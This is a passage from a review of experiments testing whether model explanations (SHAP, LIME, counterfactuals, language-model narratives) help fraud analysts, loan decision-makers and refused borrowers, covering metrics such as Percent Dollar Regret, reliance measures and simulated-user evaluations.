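- The main measure was money lost instead of accuracy.

A placebo explanation looks like a real explanation but has no useful content. One version listed six inputs picked at random from the model's inputs. The other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or whether the amount contained a 4. Random explanations served earlier as a check on faithfulness metrics, and here they test how analysts respond to explanations. If a placebo helps analysts as much as SHAP does, the benefit comes from having something to read, perhaps because it makes people slow down and think.

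### Percent Dollar Regret

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, and approving everything would score 85% here, better than the real analysts managed in any arm. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measure Percent Dollar Regret (PDR), the revenue lost to mistakes as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

PDR = [ Σ over wrongly declined purchases of (β + δλ)v + Σ over missed frauds of αv ] / Σ over legitimate purchases of (1 + λ)v

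v is the value of the purchase. λ = 3 is the customer's expected future business, as a multiple of that value. β = 0.5 is the chance that a wrongful decline loses the sale, and δ = 0.1 is the chance that it loses the customer. α = 3 is the cost of a missed fraud, again as a multiple of the purchase. The paper prints α as −3, but with the formula as printed this would make missing a fraud profitable. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues' 2023 preprint of the same paper describes it as a penalty of three times the transaction's value, so it belongs in the formula as a positive number.

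Suppose an analyst reviews nine legitimate purchases and one fraudulent one, each worth $100. Perfect decisions would earn 9 × 4 × $100 = $3,600, where the factor of 4 includes future business.

| Decisions | Accuracy | Loss | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the fraud and one legitimate purchase | 90% | (0.5 + 0.1 × 3) × $100 = $80 | 2.2% |
| Approves all ten | 90% | 3 × $100 = $300 | 8.3% |

The accuracy is the same, but the missed fraud costs almost four times as much. But if the fraud had been worth only $20, missing it would have cost $60, less than wrongly declining a $100 purchase.

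The parameters also imply a rule for when to decline. Approving a purchase with a probability of fraud p costs 3pv on average, and declining it costs 0.8(1 − p)v. The two are equal at p = 0.8/3.8, so an analyst who wants to minimise PDR should decline any purchase with more than a 21% chance of being fraudulent.

Some of these numbers are guesses, such as β, which the researchers set at one half because they could not tell from the data how often a declined customer pays with another card. They recalculated PDR over a range of values for every parameter and found no significant difference between arms for any combination.

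An analyst could get a PDR of zero by escalating every case, because Amarasinghe and colleagues assume that the senior analyst always gets escalated cases right. They account for this by adding ten minutes to the decision time for each escalation, so PDR makes sense only when reported with decision time.

### What the explanations changed

| What the analysts saw | PDR | Average time | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Approved | Escalated |
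|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 48.6% | 71.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 49.3% | 80.8% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 38.4% | 83.1% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 40.5% | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 38.7% | 85.2% | 2.6% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 38.7% | 85.5% | 1.2% |
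| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 29.9% | 85.8% | 1.6% |

The score saved 28 seconds per transaction. Escalations fell by 3.7 percentage points, which at ten minutes each accounts for 22 of those seconds. Accuracy rose by almost six points, but PDR hardly moved because the analysts caught the same share of frauds and only made fewer mistakes on legitimate transactions, which cost less.

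Adding an explanation to the score did not significantly improve PDR, accuracy or escalations with any of the three explainers. SHAP explanations slowed decisions by 16 seconds (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter explanations by 14 seconds (p = 0.03). LIME's 6-second slowdown was not significant. About 6 of SHAP's 16 seconds came from only five extra escalations in 500 transactions, so reading the explanations probably added less than 16 seconds.

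Irrelevant facts slowed the analysts by 11 seconds (p = 0.08), which suggests the delay comes from having more to look at rather than from anything specific to SHAP. In interviews afterwards, one analyst described double-checking the explanations against the data. Another had stopped using explanations that made no sense and found that this saved time.

The analysts were more confident when they had explanations. They gave the top confidence rating to 24% of decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. With placebo explanations, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone, and they rated the available information as worse than when they had only the raw data. So they could tell sensible explanations from placebos, but their decisions were no better with the sensible ones.

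Asking analysts which explainer they prefer is a poor way to choose one. In Jesus and colleagues' experiment, LIME was the least popular of the three explainers, possibly because it was repetitive. It used only 34 of the 111 inputs, and one of them appeared in 90% of its explanations. In the later experiment, the same analysts were most confident with LIME, which also had the highest PDR.

The two experiments conflict less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They write that the earlier experiment found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues state that the gain over the score was not significant. The main conflict is over the score, which lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other. The change in the fraud rate may well explain this difference.

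### "No effect found" is not "no effect"

A result that isn't significant may mean that explanations do nothing, or that the experiment was too small to detect their effect. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives 90% intervals for the analysts' PDR, which help to distinguish the two. The interval is 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and 7.8% to 11.6% with SHAP. Together, these intervals imply that adding SHAP could do anything from cutting PDR by 2.4 percentage points to increasing it by 3.4. A cut of 2.4 points would eliminate a quarter of the losses, which most retailers would welcome. The results give no reason to expect such a benefit, but they don't rule it out.

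The results don't rule out harm either. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38–41% with the real explanations. Each arm had only about 75 frauds, so a gap of ten points could easily be due to chance, but it could also be a real effect.

A lender or retailer should therefore decide before the experiment what improvement would justify the cost of explanations, then check whether the interval excludes it. If that improvement is one percentage point of PDR, narrowing the uncertainty from ±2.9 points to ±1 takes about 4,200 transactions per arm instead of 500. At one minute per transaction, each arm would need 70 hours of review.

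The evidence for the slowdown is only slightly stronger than the evidence for any finding about money. The researchers again used a 10% threshold, and they estimate that an experiment of this size had only about a 70% chance of detecting a slowdown as large as the one they observed. In the earlier experiment, analysts were slightly faster with TreeInterpreter than with the score alone.

### Designing a study with very few experts

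The study had only three analysts, too few to give explanations to some and use the others as a control group. The researchers instead randomly assigned transactions to arms, and each analyst worked in every arm. This design is sensible because analysts differ greatly in speed, but some problems remain.

One problem is the order of the arms. Every analyst started with the data alone, moved on to the score and then saw the explanations, with SHAP first and the placebos last. Jesus and colleagues chose this kind of sequence so that people could get used to each new piece of information. But it makes anything else that changed over time look like an effect of the explanations. The approval rate rose from 72% in the first arm to about 86% in the placebo arms, possibly because the analysts had learned that fraud was rare, or grown tired. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that random explanations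 took less time than SHAP because the analysts had by then learned to ignore explanations.

Rotating the order largely solves this. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) offers an example from a neighbouring field.

 In that study, 12 security analysts and 12 students judged whether alerts were real threats, using four types of explanation in an order that differed between participants. Each person saw only four alerts per type, too few to measure an effect on losses, but the order could not favour any one type. For three fraud analysts and the three arms that matter most, the rotation would look like this:

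| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | Score only | Score and SHAP | Score and placebo |
| Analyst B | Score and SHAP | Score and placebo | Score only |
| Analyst C | Score and placebo | Score only | Score and SHAP |

Each arm now appears once in every week. Dropping the other four arms also improves precision. Split three ways, the 3,500 transactions in the seven-arm experiment would give almost 1,170 per arm, which narrows the uncertainty about PDR from ±2.9 points to about ±1.9. But rotation can't undo what analysts have learned. After a week with SHAP, an analyst may keep looking at the inputs it highlighted. Repeating the score-only arm at the end would give some idea of how much habits had changed.

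The other problem is the small number of analysts, which more transactions can't make up for. A thousand reviews by three people can show fairly precisely how those three respond to explanations, but not much about how a fourth would. Amarasinghe and colleagues allowed for differences in the analysts' speed, but this doesn't account for different reactions to explanations, which could help a novice and annoy a veteran. With so few people, a report should show each analyst's results separately. However, these three were all the analysts available for this system, so the retailer had less need to generalise than a reader at another company.

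The experiment covered one merchant, and only transactions on which the model was unsure. Explanations might be more useful when the model is confident and wrong. The analysts also received no feedback on their decisions, whereas at work they regularly hear about their mistakes and could learn which explanations to trust. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest giving analysts in each arm a training period followed by a performance review, and counting only the decisions they make afterwards.

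### A follow-up with 37 participants

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) address some of these problems in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people. The cases came from five datasets, including German Credit, HELOC and real card payments. They compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in absent inputs, with a control condition that had no explanation, and presented the conditions in random order.

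None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Three (conditional values, counterfactual values and a reference profile of averages) raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49–58%. Confidence therefore rose again without better decisions, this time in a larger and better-designed study. But only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and the uncertainty is still considerable. For the version with the best accuracy, the 95% interval for the odds of a correct decision runs from about 0.8 to 1.7 times the control. For someone who is right 80% of the time without explanations, this corresponds to being right between 76% and 87% of the time with them.

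Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine even when it is wrong. Higher confidence is a reason to check for this bias but doesn't demonstrate it. A direct test would compare how often people accept wrong scores with and without an explanation.

The researchers also checked whether computed measures, such as deletion curves and stability, predict what people think of an explanation. Explanations that scored better on these measures did not get higher ratings for clarity or confidence. The paper concludes that the measures are also "decoupled" from usefulness for decisions, but this analysis tested only clarity and confidence. When no explanation improves accuracy, a measure has little improvement to predict. A bank should still test faithfulness, because a refusal notice has to be accurate whether or not it helps an analyst.

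### Replacing the analysts with models

Since analysts' time is so expensive, Martin and colleagues tried simulated user studies, or SimEvals, on the same task. A SimEval replaces the analyst with a machine-learning model:

1. Collect past transactions whose fraud status is known.
2. Give the simulated analyst whatever the real one would see, here the transaction, the score and the explanation.
3. Train it to predict which transactions are fraudulent.
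4. Repeat without the explanation, and compare the results on new transactions.

If the explanation contains useful information that is hard to get from the rest of the screen, the model that sees it should do better. Martin and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each arm on 1,000 transactions and tested it on another 500. These are the PDR figures:

| Information | Simulated analyst | Real analysts | Fraud model alone |
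|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 9.7% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| With SHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| With LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% | 16.4% |

No explainer was significantly better than the score alone, for either the simulated or the real analysts. Martin and colleagues see this as initial evidence that SimEvals could screen explainers before a user study. The two results agree, but this is weak evidence because both experiments were too small to detect moderate effects. For example, the interval for the simulated analyst with only the score runs from 4.7% to 12.7%.

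The ranking of the simulated analysts is even less informative. Each arm used different transactions, and the last column shows how the original fraud model performed on them. That model doesn't use explanations, so its results vary only because some sets of transactions were harder. The simulated analysts rank in the same order, with TreeInterpreter best and LIME worst, but the one with LIME improved the most over the fraud model. A fairer comparison would test every explainer on the same transactions, which is easy with simulated analysts because they keep no memory of earlier trials.

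The simulated analysts also imitated individual decisions poorly, predicting which transactions the real analysts would decline only about as well as the fraud score did. Martin and colleagues intend SimEvals only to measure how much predictive information an explanation offers, not to copy how people think. An explanation that adds no information might still help a person by pointing to the right field among 112. A good SimEval result is therefore a stronger reason to run a study with analysts than a bad result is to drop an explainer.

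Language models are another possible substitute. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 of them on adapted versions of five human studies, none of which involved finance professionals. The models' rankings of explanation types were mostly positively correlated with people's. But the study closest to the fraud task had only three conditions to rank, and nine of the 14 models had a rank correlation of exactly 0.5 with the human ranking, which half of all random orderings would match or exceed. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to complement user studies, not replace them.

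According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), language models simulating study participants can produce significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. If this carries over to explanations, a simulated panel of fraud analysts could easily show a benefit where real analysts showed none.

### Credit officers, auditors and investors

There seems to be no comparable experiment with credit officers, auditors or investment professionals. Recent studies come close, but each lacks something.

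Some studies examine how loan officers use AI but don't test explanations. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered an experiment, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, that varies the AI signals loan officers see. They planned to recruit 200 participants, including underwriters and loan officers. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used records from a company that lends to small businesses. They found that loan officers increased profit more, compared with the AI's recommendations alone, when decisions relied more on soft information, meaning knowledge hard to put into a database. An explanation of the model can't supply this knowledge, but it might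 show an officer that the model lacks it.

Other studies measure opinions of explanations. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 professionals rated two formats for explaining suspicious cryptocurrency transactions on trust, clarity and similar qualities, but didn't have to decide whether anything was suspicious. Such ratings are poor evidence that a format helps, because confidence rose in the fraud experiments without an improvement in performance.

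People may also choose not to look at explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants who played loan officers sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment and the explanations could reveal discrimination. An experiment that always shows the explanation would miss this, so a study with real loan officers should include an arm where they have to click to see the explanation.

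Such a study would take longer than one on fraud if it used new applications, because a loan can take years to default. Using past loans would avoid the wait, but outcomes are known only for accepted applicants, so the study couldn't show whether explanations help loan officers recognise good applicants whom the lender turned away.

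## Testing explanations with borrowers and lay participants

Borrowers who are refused credit have to decide whether to challenge the decision. A natural test of an explanation for borrowers is therefore whether it helps people tell when a credit decision is wrong. Members of the public can do this task and are much easier to recruit than fraud analysts, so the experiments can be far larger.

### Can people tell when a credit decision is wrong?

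*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) is a research note for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. It reports an experiment that tested explanations with 8,860 UK adults. Each participant imagined being five different credit-card applicants. For each one, they read the applicant's profile, which they had to treat as true, and then a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or answer that they didn't know. The researchers warned participants that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for every correct answer.

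The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of explanation:

- The data-centric explanation listed all six pieces of information available to the algorithm, such as income and utilisation, with the average for past applicants and the source of each. It didn't show which ones the algorithm had used.
- The features-based explanation listed only the inputs that the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it raised or lowered the chance of approval.
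- The combination added averages and sources to the features-based explanation.
- The last explanation was the combination plus the exact decision rule, for example that more than 0.5 debt collection accounts means rejection.

The algorithm was a simple decision tree that predicted missed payments. It got two of the five applications right, one approval and one refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals, each with a different fault. In one, the lender's message listed a debt collection account that wasn't in the applicant's profile. In another, the algorithm refused someone because of a single debt collection account, ignoring an income of £180,000 and a utilisation of 11%. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000.

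The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the data-centric explanation, and the difference in percentage points for the other three.

| | Data-centric | Features-based | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal using wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal relying on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
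| Refusal ignoring income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Confident about challenging | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Two of the explanations helped people slightly when the data was wrong, but all three that described the algorithm's logic made people worse at challenging faulty logic. The last two columns differ only in whether the explanation included the decision rule, so comparing them isolates the rule's effect. Adding the rule cut correct answers from 71% to 59% for the refusal that relied on one input, and from 36% to 31% for the one that ignored income.

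Confidence moved in the opposite direction. The question was how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong, so they could be readier to object to a mistake and still be less likely to notice one.

### Why describing the logic led to fewer challenges

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses, but acknowledge that they didn't design the experiment to test either. One is that simple errors stand out more when there is less to read. In the wrong-data case, the data-centric message had six rows, while the other messages had only one, the false debt collection account. They add that this advantage could disappear with an algorithm that uses more inputs. The other hypothesis is that a description of the logic encourages people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule, rather than whether the rule is any good.

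The effect of adding the rule fits the second hypothesis well, but the rest of the gap may have a simpler cause. For the applicant who earned £180,000, the data-centric message showed that income next to the £43,166 average for past applicants. The other messages left income out because the algorithm hadn't used it, so people saw it only in the profile, with nothing to compare it to. They may have challenged the refusal less often because the message didn't remind them of the applicant's strengths.

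The data-centric explanation didn't show which inputs the algorithm had used, so nobody could have learned from it that the refusal relied on only one. People probably challenged the decision because the applicant looked like a good risk, so their objections don't show that they understood the algorithm better. The features-based explanation did contain evidence of the fault, since its table had a single row, yet fewer people who saw it objected. This is a concern for US refusal notices, which also name only the factors that counted.

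### What the FCA experiment leaves open

The researchers counted an answer as correct if it agreed with their own predictions of who would miss a payment. That standard is debatable for the applicant with the £280,000 income, who had also used 80% of a £2,000 credit limit, paid off only 2% of their credit, and had a recent late payment or overdue account. A cautious lender might well refuse this person, so the participants who didn't challenge the refusal weren't obviously wrong.

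The mix of cases also made challenging refusals a good strategy. Three of the four refusals were wrong, so someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal would have scored 80%, nearly as much as the best group. An explanation that made people more accepting could therefore lower their scores much more than it could raise them. It might have prevented pointless challenges to correct refusals, but the only correct refusal was too obvious to show this, since the applicant had four debt collection accounts and had used 96% of their credit limit.

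Every group received an explanation, because Belton and colleagues thought it would be uninformative to ask people to judge a decision without telling them anything about how the lender made it. The experiment can therefore rank the four explanations but can't show whether any of them is better than none. The applicants were also hypothetical, and a small decision tree is much easier to describe than a boosted model with hundreds of inputs. Belton and colleagues warn that the results may be specific to their design.

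### Lay people in the role of loan officer

Other experiments ask members of the public to make the lending decision themselves, with help from an AI. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, divided 288 people into six groups. One saw only the loan application. Another also saw the AI's prediction, its confidence, and its accuracy on test data, which was 83%. The remaining four groups saw all this and one type of explanation:

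- three similar applications, with the AI's prediction for each
- a chart of SHAP values
- an if-then rule from Anchors
- three counterfactuals

All participants practised on eight loans with feedback, then decided on eight more without it, for a bonus of 12p per correct answer. The researchers deliberately chose loans that the AI often got wrong, so it was right on only five of the final eight.

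Cau and Spano expected SHAP to produce the most accurate decisions. They required a p-value below 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses, and neither SHAP (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) met that threshold. Both were apparently compared with the group that had no AI. If so, even a significant result could have come from the AI's prediction instead of the explanation.

They then ran an unplanned analysis that separated the loans the AI got right from those it got wrong. They conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct predictions, but their coefficients suggest that the benefit came almost entirely from people rejecting incorrect ones. If they coded the variables in the usual way, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong, and by only 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 when it was right. Helping people reject bad advice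 would be more valuable than the effect they report, but the evidence for it is 48 people's decisions on three loans.

Participants who saw the AI's prediction agreed with it 69% of the time on the five loans where it was right and 77% of the time on the three where it was wrong. They were right on 52% of decisions overall, but would have been right on 62.5% if they had always followed the AI. They agreed with it in 84% of decisions when it showed high confidence and 61% when it showed low confidence. The high-confidence predictions included two that were wrong.

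Participants who agreed with a wrong prediction may not have trusted the AI blindly. People can easily misjudge the same loans the AI does, so these participants might have made the same mistake alone. Cau and Spano acknowledge that their design makes it hard to separate independent reasoning from reliance on the AI, because participants saw the prediction before deciding.

### When people follow the AI more often

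He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, dealt with this problem by asking for two decisions on each loan. Their 306 participants first judged each application without the AI's advice, then saw the advice and could change their decision. The AI was right on seven of the ten loans. One group saw only the advice, and four groups could also explore explanations, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and the effects of changing an input. Of these four, one used a dashboard, one used a chat assistant with preset questions, one used a version of that assistant that compared the AI's reasons with the participant's own, and one could type any question to an assistant run by a language model.

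He and colleagues measure reliance only where the person's first decision differed from the AI's advice:

RAIR = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

RSR = refusals to switch to wrong advice / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

RAIR stands for relative positive AI reliance and RSR for relative positive self-reliance. Both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table's accuracy figures for right and wrong advice are calculated from overall accuracy and the share of decisions that agreed with the AI.

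| Shown with the advice | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Overall accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76% | 30% | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 15% | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Preset chat | 90% | 13% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Preset chat with comparison | 85% | 15% | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Language-model chat | 87% | 7% | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 |

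Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. This made them more accurate on the seven loans where the advice was right and less accurate on the three where it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups. No group did as well as the AI alone, which scored 70%. Explanations also lengthened the average session, from 22 minutes with the advice alone to 34 with the dashboard and 62 with the language-model chat.

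Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on how often the AI in the experiment is right. Suppose people followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the table. If the AI was right on 90% of loans, accuracy would be 79% with the language-model chat and 71% with the advice alone. If it was right on only half of the loans, accuracy would be 47% with the chat and 53% with the advice alone. An experimenter can therefore make the same explanation look helpful or harmful by choosing which loans to include.

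RAIR and RSR avoid this problem only when read together. Always switching gives a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero, and never switching gives the reverse. Someone who switches at random in a share f of disagreements can expect a RAIR of f and an RSR of 1 − f, which add up to 1. Explanations that help people tell good advice from bad should push the sum above 1. In this experiment, it was 0.92 with the advice alone and between 0.59 and 0.83 with explanations. These sums may be too low if the averages count people who had no relevant cases as zeros. RSR is also noisy here because the AI was wrong on three loans, so each person's figure rests on at most three decisions.

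The researchers think the likely cause is an illusion of explanatory depth, where people feel they understand something better than they do. Participants who reported more understanding and trust also tended to rely on the AI too much. When the researchers compared the three inputs each person considered most important with the SHAP ranking, the language-model group's choices matched significantly less well than those of the other groups given explanations.

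### Satisfaction, trust and comprehension

Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect, but they can be higher for explanations that help people less. In the FCA experiment, 62% of people given the data-centric explanation thought they had enough information, compared with 78% of those given the combination and the rule, who made the most mistakes. Cau and Spano's participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP, yet counterfactuals came slightly closer to improving their accuracy.

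The same caution applies when people rate their own understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding AI-written explanations to charts of a model's behaviour raised 128 participants' average rating of their understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5. Only a test with right and wrong answers could show whether they actually understood more.

Trust is a poor goal in itself because some models shouldn't be trusted. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), where participants made loan decisions, average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without an explanation and 4.22 with an interactive one. If the model is bad, an explanation that raises trust in it has failed. A more informative measure would be how much more people trust a model that researchers know to be good than one they know to be bad, since a useful explanation should widen that gap.

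Some researchers measure behaviour instead of asking for ratings. Participants in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) chose whether they or an AI should estimate the price of a house. They also predicted what the AI's estimate would be, a common test of whether people understand a model. Only counterfactual explanations that give a range of values instead of a single value significantly improved both measures compared with no explanation.

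But choosing the AI more often makes sense only when the AI is more accurate. Predicting a model's output is also different from noticing that the output is wrong. Anyone who read the FCA's decision rule could predict that a single debt collection account would lead to refusal, yet the people who saw the rule were the least likely to object to it.

Comprehension questions have right and wrong answers, but the results depend on the choice of questions. Belton and colleagues asked which change to the profile would do most to get a refused application approved. The three groups given explanations of the algorithm's logic scored 16 to 18 points higher than the data-centric group, which scored 67%. This isn't surprising, because only their explanations labelled an input as "most important". But this didn't help them challenge a bad decision.

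A second comprehension question has an unclear answer. The research note says it is about debt collection accounts, but in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the question is how annual income influences the algorithm. The algorithm considered only debt collection accounts for this applicant, so "income has no effect" would be a reasonable reply. Researchers should publish their questions with the answers they counted as correct.

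Comprehension tests also tend to leave out questions the explanation can't answer, which are the ones people most often get wrong. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people who had applied for credit cards. The interviewees saw a chart of SHAP values for a credit-limit application, and all nine correctly identified which inputs mattered most. But four also inferred from the chart what would happen if an input went up or down, which SHAP values don't show.

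Our 40-year-old borrower could make a similar mistake and conclude from utilisation's Shapley value of 6.4 percentage points of risk that paying off the cards would get the application approved. The lender would still flag it, because the delinquency and the credit lines alone are worth 10 points on the scorecard.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online with ten questions, six of which could not be answered from the explanation shown. Every question offered "cannot tell from this explanation" as a possible answer, so someone who chose it every time would have scored 60%. Participants who saw SHAP charts without further help scored well below that, at 49.3% overall. They got 67.6% of the answerable questions right, which implies that they recognised only about 37% of the unanswerable ones. A chatbot that pointed out what the chart couldn't show, and then offered an explanation that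 could, raised the overall score to 76.0% in a later test without the chatbot.

### What lay participants can and can't show

Lay participants are reasonable stand-ins for borrowers when testing whether people can understand a message, since most borrowers have no training in machine learning either. Large samples also make it possible to detect small differences. The FCA experiment had about 2,215 people per group, enough to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points, which the studies with three fraud analysts could not do. If many paid participants misread a refusal notice in a quiet online survey, a lender has good reason to rewrite it before sending it to customers.

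Real refused applicants differ from the experiment's participants in ways that could change the results in either direction. They know their own history, so they might spot a false debt collection account faster than someone who read a made-up profile a minute earlier. But they may also be upset, skim the letter, or assume that the lender must be right. Challenging a decision in the experiment took one click, while a real challenge takes time and evidence. The participants also knew that the algorithm could be wrong and that they would earn money for catching its mistakes.

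Studies with lay participants tell us much less about loan officers. Cau and Spano's participants rated their experience of approving loans at 1.83 out of 5, and many had probably never seen a loan application from the lender's side. An officer knows roughly how many applicants default, sees hundreds of cases and has to answer for bad loans. This experience might make officers better at rejecting wrong advice, or it might make them ignore the explanation. An explanation could therefore help lay participants but not officers, or the reverse. Lay people aren't the only ones who misread explanations, though, as Xuan and colleagues cite research showing that data scientists often misuse explanation tools.

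These experiments also end once participants decide whether to accept or challenge the outcome. A lender could randomly send refused applicants different versions of its notice, all accurate and lawful. It could then count how many people dispute an entry in their record, how many disputes succeed, and how many applicants later qualify for credit. The number of disputes alone would be a poor measure, because a confusing notice might increase it as much as a helpful one.

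## Testing explanations that involve language models

A paragraph of plain English is easier to read than a chart of SHAP values. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) reports that financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values into text for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers. In this setup, a separate credit model makes the decision and the language model only describes the SHAP values, so the text should match them. Some researchers instead let a language model make the lending decision and explain it, in which case the reasons it gives should match its behaviour. Others apply Shapley values to a language model that reads financial documents, to find which passages drove its answer. The evaluator then has to check how the answer changes when those passages are removed.

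### Turning attributions into prose

A written explanation of a credit model can be wrong because the text misreports the attributions or because the attributions misdescribe the model. Tests such as comprehensiveness and infidelity check the attributions but not the text. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) devised a test for the text that takes the SHAP table as correct. A second language model reads the text and extracts each input's rank, direction and value, along with any reason given for its effect. A simple program then compares the ranks, directions and values with the SHAP table.

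An evaluator can turn this into five checks:

1. **Factors:** the text names every input it should, and no others.
2. **Signs:** each input raises or lowers the risk as the attributions indicate.
3. **Order:** the most important inputs come first.
4. **Numbers:** the values match the application.
5. **Causes:** the application or the model supports every reason given for an input's effect.

Suppose the refused applicant with four adverse factors also has $3,000 in savings, which lower the log-odds of default by 1.

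| Input | Applicant's value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Past delinquencies | 1 | +3.0 |
| Recent inquiries | 4 | +2.5 |
| Credit history | 14 months | +2.0 |
| Utilisation | 71% | +2.0 |
| Savings | $3,000 | −1.0 |

A language model might write:

> The most important reason for our decision was a past delinquency. Your four recent credit inquiries came next; they show that other lenders have turned you down. Your 14-month credit history, your use of 71% of your available credit and your savings of only $3,000 also raised your risk.

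The text scores 100% on factors, order and numbers, and 80% on signs because it gives the wrong sign for savings, which lowered the risk. The claim about other lenders is invented, since an inquiry doesn't reveal how the other lender decided, but none of these scores reflects the invented cause. The SHAP table doesn't show why an input matters, so a person has to check claims about causes, or the lender can instruct the language model not to make any.

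Correcting both errors would make the text match the table, but for this applicant, the input with the largest Shapley value still isn't the one most worth fixing. If the text includes advice, the lender should test it by running the credit model on a record in which the applicant has followed it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that an explanation can be faithful to the decision rules and still be useless to the applicant. When several problems each justify a refusal, fixing only the one that the explanation cites doesn't change the decision.

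### Errors that sound right

The error about savings is typical. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 100 refusals from the German Credit data, using each applicant's top three inputs by SHAP value. The table shows the percentage of correct statements.

| Language model | Signs | Order | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0 | 84.0 | 98.9 |
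| GPT-4.1 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Mistral Large | 81.0 | 72.3 | 90.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8 | 70.3 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5 | 74.0 | 96.1 |

Across this dataset and three others, 86% of the sign errors presented a favourable input as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In German Credit, for example, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk but sounds like a weakness, and GPT-4o mini never described it correctly.

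The errors also affected women more than men. GPT-4o mini tended to put the checking account first whatever its SHAP rank. The checking account was less often the top factor for women, so the text was right about the top factor for 65% of women and 90% of men. Withholding the applicant's sex from the language model wouldn't solve this, because the errors came from the other inputs.

Language models are trained on a lot of text about why lenders refuse people, and they seem to fall back on it when the attributions are surprising. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested this by reversing the signs in SHAP tables before giving them to four language models. In the resulting texts, between 15% and 31% of the signs matched the original table instead of the reversed one. With genuine tables, the same models got at most 4% of signs wrong.

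Plausibility is a poor guide to whether a fluent explanation is faithful. Readers expect much the same things that a language model tends to write, so they won't notice a false statement that fits their expectations, and a true but surprising one looks like a mistake to them. The problem is worst for a model validator. If a credit model penalises applications sent at night, a language model might replace this odd reason with a sensible one or invent a justification for it.

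*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a case in which a credit risk model predicted a 94% chance of default on a loan as large as the borrower's annual income. The written explanation was fluent and attributed the risk to the borrower's age, income, home ownership and reason for borrowing. Three of these four claims had the wrong sign, and the explanation omitted the loan amount, which had by far the largest attribution. This single case doesn't show how common such failures are.

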